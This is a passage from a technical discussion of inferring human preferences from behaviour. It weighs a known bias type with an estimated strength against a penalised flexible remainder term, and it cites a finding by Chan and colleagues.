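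The middle course also fits Chan and colleagues' finding that knowing the type of a bias but not its strength is often much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. The known part can specify the type, and the observer can estimate the strength from the data. A flexible remainder is harder to trust, because the observer does not count any pattern it absorbs as something the person wants. With a strict penalty on the remainder, the observer mistakes unlisted biases for preferences, while with a loose one the observer may miss real preferences because the remainder absorbs them. Tasks with known rewards can help set the penalty, but only if people plan in those tasks as they do elsewhere.
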